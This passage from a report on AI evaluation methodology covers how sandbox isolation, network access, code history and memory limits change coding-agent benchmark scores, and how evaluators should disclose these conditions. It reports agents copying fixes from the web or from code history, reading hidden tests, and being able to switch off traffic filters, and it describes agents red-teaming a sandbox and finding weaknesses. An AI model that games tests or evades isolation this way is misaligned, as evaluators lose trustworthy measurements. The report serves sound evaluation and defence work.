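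OpenAI used an easier version of the same virology test, in which the model picks one correct option. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. On the version that the test's builders recommend, where the model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The builders published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so the company can't be blamed for not following it. But a reader who saw only the 59% scores would have missed a real increase in dangerous knowledge.

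Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the test requires a model to recall facts or to plan. Anthropic could publish one question, with the dangerous parts removed, and keep the rest private.

STREAM measures disclosure, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad test. McCaslin also helped write both the standard and the comparison, though Stein-Perlman independently identified one of the same gaps. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The company concluded that the model was still below its danger threshold but did not explain what score would have crossed it.

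The comparison also left out companies that had disclosed too little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1.

### Newer comparisons

The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, covers more kinds of risk than STREAM, but in less detail. Independent experts graded the risk assessments of nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four failed. Meta had no tests of manipulation, and xAI had published no data on whether its model could do AI research.

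None of the nine companies had run a trial for its flagship model comparing how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model. Hardly any had a truly independent review of their safety tests. The grades partly reflect companies' willingness to disclose, since the institute relied mainly on public information and only five companies answered its survey. An F can mean that a company did no testing or that it published none.

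Reporting on ordinary benchmarks is no better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to check it against. For the 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. These figures cover only what reached a shared database, so some settings may have been in the original reports and been lost in copying.

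### A shared format

That database is Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues built with researchers from many institutions. It stores results from papers, leaderboards and evaluation software in one format that a computer can read. Each record has up to five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they developed the model |
| Model | The model's name, and how the evaluator reached it |
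| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and the number of samples |
| Results | The scores, their uncertainty, and whether higher is better |
| Items (optional) | Each prompt, reply and grade |

Contributors may leave gaps, and the format marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. This lets the database include old results that a stricter standard would reject. Nobody can quietly overwrite an accepted record, so errors require an explicit correction or retraction. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both results. LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because two groups used different evaluation software.

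The optional block about items is the most useful for finding gaps in coverage. In their check of HELM, Batzner and colleagues found that the official replies from the model Pythia on one reasoning test were empty, and each had scored zero. When they ran the model themselves, it gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. Someone who saw only the official average would have thought that Pythia had failed the test, even though the official run contained no answers to score.

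Most records contain much less information than the format allows. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, evaluators identified the platform that ran the model only 2% of the time. The format also only partly supports tests with images or several agents, and none of its five blocks is specifically for runs that never reached the grader. Evaluators can put a flow table in the field for additional details, but requiring counts of planned and graded runs would be better, because a program could then calculate the bounds for every score in the database.

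## What must be reported when experimental arms ran under different isolation?

An experiment's *arms* are the configurations it compares, such as two models or two versions of an agent's software. Even when a flow table accounts for every run, the runs that counted may have taken place under different isolation conditions. If one arm could reach the internet and the other couldn't, internet access may explain part of the gap between their scores. Readers can judge this only if the report gives each arm's isolation conditions.

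### How each condition can change a score

An agent with network access can look up answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the model found the fix on the web and copied it nearly word for word. Network access also has legitimate uses, such as installing a software package, and blocking it can make a task impossible. In nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests contact outside websites, so even a correct solution times out offline, as Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Arctic-SWE* (2026). (This is a different Liu from the one who audited HAL.)

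Files in the sandbox can also reveal the answer. Liu and colleagues examined 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro in an open sandbox and found that the agent read the tests from the official fix in 13 of them. Jain describes a subtler clue in a task based on a 2019 bug, where the sandbox already contained a repaired copy of the program. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had fixed it and looked for the fix.

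If the sandbox contains a project's whole code history, the agent doesn't need the network to find the answer. In 17 of the 60 attempts, it found the official fix in the history. When Liu and colleagues trained a model in sandboxes with the full history, the share of attempts in which it searched later versions of the code rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200. The current sandboxes for SWE-bench Verified no longer include later versions, but those for SWE-bench Pro do. The same harness settings can therefore expose the answers on one test and not the other.

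State left by earlier runs can help an agent, as leftover code history once helped Anthropic's model, but it can also cause errors. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a full disk caused 85 errors during grading. After clearing the disk, Arjmandi re-graded 114 suspect runs without error. If such errors count as failures, an arm that runs late on a filling disk scores lower than it should.

#### Memory and processor limits

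Agents run programs of their own, which need memory. The software that manages a container usually has two memory settings, an amount it guarantees and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes what happened when the company set both to the same value on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A brief spike in memory use could end a run, and infrastructure errors were surprisingly common. Anthropic then tested the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. Three of them show the pattern:

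| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About +2 points |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, often in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was also solving tasks it couldn't solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, which can exhaust a small memory allocation before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, so the memory limit affects which models' approach succeeds.

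On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, giving the agent five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points (227 problems, ten attempts each). Processor speed can also affect scores when runs have a time limit. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its model service was busier at some hours, but did not measure this.

Anthropic recommends that evaluators publish both memory settings for each task and choose them so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. This standard is looser than it sounds, because the 2-point rise in the table counted as noise. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the conditions.

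### Two models, two conditions

Suppose model A scores 70% with network access and model B scores 60% without it. A appears to be 10 points better. The evaluator then runs both models under both conditions:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With network access | 70% | 72% | −2 points |
| Without network access | 58% | 60% | −2 points |
| Effect of access | +12 points | +12 points | |

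The ranking reverses. The original gap was the effect of the network on A plus the difference between the models without it:

70 − 60 = (70 − 58) + (58 − 60) = 12 − 2

A 2-point lead may be chance, though. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. The evaluator can safely say that A's 10-point lead came from the network, but needs more runs to say that B is better.

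In this example, network access helps both models equally. Real models differ more. Jain tested several on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bugs in a range of programming languages, first in a standard harness and then in a strict one that removed the code history and blocked most of the internet:

| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Composer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 79.15% | 76.33% | +2.8 points |
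| Strict harness | 71.60% | 76.06% | −4.5 points |

Cursor makes Composer and published the study, so this result went against the company's interest. Jain gives no margins of error, but the effects on SWE-bench Pro were larger still. There, Composer fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and Opus 4.8 from 87.1% to 73.0%, while Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Measuring the effect of isolation on one model therefore doesn't reveal its effect on another. Showing that the effects differ also takes about twice as many runs per cell as showing a simple gap between two scores, because chance affects all four scores.

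### What to claim when two cells are missing

Filling all four cells is expensive, though METR did it for o3 when it changed both its tasks and its harness. An evaluator who has only the original two scores could write:

> Model A scored 70% with network access, and Model B scored 60% without it. We did not test either model under the other's condition, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the models.

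Without the network, A would lead only if access had added less than 10 points to its score. Jain measured effects ranging from less than 1 point to more than 20, so nobody can assume that the effect on A was below 10.

The evaluator can make a stronger claim when the more restricted arm wins. Suppose B had scored 75% without the network and A 70% with it. If network access never lowers a score, A would score at most 70% without it and B at least 75% with it, so B would lead under either condition. The assumption is plausible, since all 18 configurations in Jain's table for SWE-bench Multilingual scored lower in the strict harness. But the evaluator should state the assumption, and the lead still has to be larger than chance could produce.

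Estimating a missing cell by counting runs in which the agent looked up the answer as failures can overcorrect badly. In the open sandbox, the model that Liu and colleagues tested solved 39 of 60 attempts, but cheated in 19 of those successes. Counting those 19 as failures would leave 20 successes, or 33%, yet the same model solved 50% in isolation. Similarly, on SWE-bench Pro, Jain's auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Counting those as failures would cut its score to about 32%, far below the 73.0% it achieved in the strict harness. The models could evidently have solved many of these bugs themselves but looked up the answer instead.

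The fall from 65% to 50% could be chance, since each setting had only 60 attempts, but the transcripts clearly show the cheating. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so part of the drop under isolation may come from losing undeserved passes on those tasks.

An evaluator who can run only one matched pair should choose the isolation condition that best fits the question. Isolation suits a test of whether a model can repair a bug by itself. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, it may give false reassurance, because a real attacker would have internet access.

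### Comparing with other people's scores

The restricted-arm argument appears in *Arctic-SWE*, a study of how to train small coding models. Liu and colleagues removed the code history and blocked outside traffic during both training and testing. Their best 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while FrogNano's developers had reported 61.5% for their rival model of the same size. Liu and colleagues say that isolation lowers their scores, so comparisons with results from open sandboxes understate their models' performance.

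That is reasonable, but isolation also changed the set of tasks. Liu and colleagues left out nine tasks that need the network and eight with other defects, so their score covers 483 tasks. A score of 65.0% on those tasks would be 62.8% on the full 500 if the model would have failed all 17 missing tasks, and 66.2% if it would have passed them all. Leaving them out could have raised the score by about 2 points, which might cancel the disadvantage of isolation. Incomplete task sets are not unusual. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

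Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by running FrogNano in their own sandbox on the same 483 tasks. It scored 60.4%, only 1.1 points below its published result, so Arctic-SWE still leads under the same isolation. The comparison still favours Arctic-SWE in one way, because the researchers reported each of their own models with whichever of three sampling settings (such as temperature) scored best on this test, but ran FrogNano with its developers' published settings.

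### Keeping a log of changes

Arjmandi tested whether a company's own agent software gets better results from its model than a neutral alternative does. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 80 coding tasks with Anthropic's software and with a neutral package called deepagents. GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks with OpenAI's Codex and with deepagents. Each arm had two runs per task. Every run had its own virtual machine, and Arjmandi switched off the products' built-in sandboxes so that all arms had the same limits on files, network and processes. The grader scored 792 of the 800 planned runs, which included two side tests of other models.

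| Model | Company's software | Neutral software | Difference (95% interval) | Memory per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) | 8 GB for both |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) | 4 GB for Codex, 8 GB for deepagents |

Some runs had crashed for lack of memory, so Arjmandi raised it to 8 GB for the affected arms and left Codex at 4 GB. This was one of seven numbered amendments, which also cut the number of tasks from 120 to 80 and the repeats for some arms from three to two. Arjmandi logged each amendment before collecting the data it affected. Readers can therefore see that Codex scored slightly higher than its rival with half the memory. The rival's extra memory is unlikely to explain Codex's small lead, but it could have reduced it.

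A log of deviations can't include one that nobody has noticed. The original plan counted a run that reached the 20-minute time limit as a failure, and the first version of the paper described the results that way. But the grader had scored whatever code existed when time ran out, and 22 of the 81 runs that reached the limit passed. Eleven of those 22 were Opus runs with the neutral software. Opus reached the limit in 32 of its 160 runs with that software, compared with one run with Anthropic's. Under the planned rule, the neutral arm would have scored 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's software would have led by almost 6 points. Arjmandi found the discrepancy in the archived data and disclosed it in a revision in September. The lead might still be chance, but which arm scored higher depends on a rule that the original paper described wrongly.

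### Arms that differ in several ways

Arjmandi kept the model fixed and changed the agent software, whereas *AgenticECO* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed both at once. Ren, Han and colleagues built a system in which AI agents repair defects in finished chip designs, and tested it on nine defects. Every method ran on the same workstation with a budget of at most 40 calls and three full checks of the design. Each repair was attempted on a copy, so a failed attempt left no changes behind. The system cleared seven defects, while two conventional methods cleared two each.

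When Ren and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, the system repaired all nine defects instead of seven. But Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex, so the test compared each model together with its software. It can't establish that one model is better at repairing chips, and with one attempt per defect, the two extra repairs could easily be luck. The comparison with the conventional methods is more reliable because the defects, workstation and budget were the same. That result still applies to the whole system and doesn't show which part made the difference.

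### Running the arms side by side

Identical settings don't guarantee identical conditions if the arms run at different times. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested several versions of a coding agent during its development. One version solved 20 of 30 tasks. Two modified versions solved 17 and 15, but they were tested in separate sessions, when the machine had a different workload. Nguyen couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the modifications and how much from the sessions.

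In a later experiment, Nguyen interleaved the arms on one machine. The five arms presented the same material to a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, in different ways, on 231 tasks with four repeats, for a total of 4,620 runs. For each task and repeat, the five arms ran back to back, in a varying order so that no arm always went first. Each run had a new container with two processors, 10 GB of memory and no network access.

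About an hour into the experiment, another program took up part of the graphics card's memory, and the runs later stopped three times. Because the arms alternated, these disturbances affected all five at about the same time. Nguyen recorded the deviations before seeing any results, so the results couldn't influence which ones were reported. No arm differed detectably from the reference arm. The largest estimated difference was −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4.

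Interleaving gives every arm the same workload, but that workload may affect some arms more than others. A busy machine pushes more runs past a time limit in a slow arm than in a fast one. The arm with the largest difference left the model's earlier reasoning out of its prompts. Its runs averaged 137 seconds, compared with 78 for the reference arm, and 11.5% of them ended unsolved at the five-minute limit, compared with 1.8%. When Nguyen treated the runs that hit the limit as missing, the estimated difference shrank to −1.3 points.

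### Isolation as checked, not as intended

A sandbox setting can fail without warning. Liu and colleagues' procedure for deleting code history carries on if a step fails, so a slow clean-up can't ruin a run. During an earlier training run, the deletion was missing, and nobody noticed for 240 steps. The researchers now check the end state, which must contain no branches or tags that could lead to later versions and no links to outside copies of the project.

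Liu and colleagues also check the network at the start of each run. The sandbox tries to contact three internal addresses of the cloud provider, and the run fails if any of them responds. Passing this check doesn't prove that the rest of the internet is out of reach, so a report should state what a check tested as well as its result. Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on settings that merely direct an agent's traffic through a filter, because the agent can see those settings and switch them off.

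Withstanding a set of prepared attacks is also weak evidence of isolation. Nguyen's first sandbox passed all 52 scripted escape tests, but AI agents assigned to attack it demonstrated four serious weaknesses. They found five more in the next two versions, which had also passed all their tests. The attacks exploited what the container shared with the surrounding system, such as files and the model server, and none broke the container itself. The seventh and final version passed 200 tests, and the agents found no serious weakness in it, but Nguyen claims only that no tested attack succeeded.

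Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that evaluators must disclose for each run whether the model could have acquired answers during the test. A benchmark's developers can't certify this in advance, because it depends on the harness and on what the model did. The paper's proposed disclosure form accepts "controlled", "not controlled" and "unknown", and treats unmonitored isolation as an assumption. Telling the model not to look for answers doesn't count as a control. Isolation failed during a cyber evaluation in July 2026 (a separate incident from AISI's), and public accounts of the failure differ.

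Such disclosures are rare. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 documents about tests in which a model could have acquired answers, and only one fully described the controls. That count is approximate because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed on this question.

A check is also more useful if readers can link it to the exact environment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends linking each verdict to the solution version, the grader version and the identity of the environment. But none of the 891 entries in Arjmandi's log identifies the exact sandbox image, although separate records identify the source files behind nearly all of them.

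### A table to print beside the results

This invented example describes a bug-fixing test of models A and B. Readers can use the dates to match each deviation to the runs it affected. Writing "unknown" is better than making an assumption. Because the arms differed in both network access and memory, the evaluator shouldn't use their scores to rank the models.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | How we verified it | Deviations and dates |
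|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open | Blocked | Every run tried five outside addresses at the start and end. A reached them all and B reached none. | None |
| Files | Task files only | Task files only | A script searched each sandbox for the hidden tests and found none. | None |
| Code history | Later versions deleted | Later versions deleted | A script searched for later versions before each run. | 17 November 2026: deletion failed in 14 of A's runs. We repeated them the next day. |
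| State left by earlier runs | New container for each run | New container for each run | No container number appears twice in the log. | None |
| Memory | 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB limit | 4 GB guaranteed, 8 GB limit | We logged peak use and every killed container. | 19 November 2026: we raised A's limit from 8 GB after six crashes. We did not repeat its earlier runs. |
| Processors and workload | Two processors on a shared machine | Two processors on a shared machine | Unknown. We did not record the machine's workload. | Unknown |
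| Time limit | 60 minutes, then a failure | 60 minutes, then a failure | We compared the log with the grades of all runs that reached the limit. | None |
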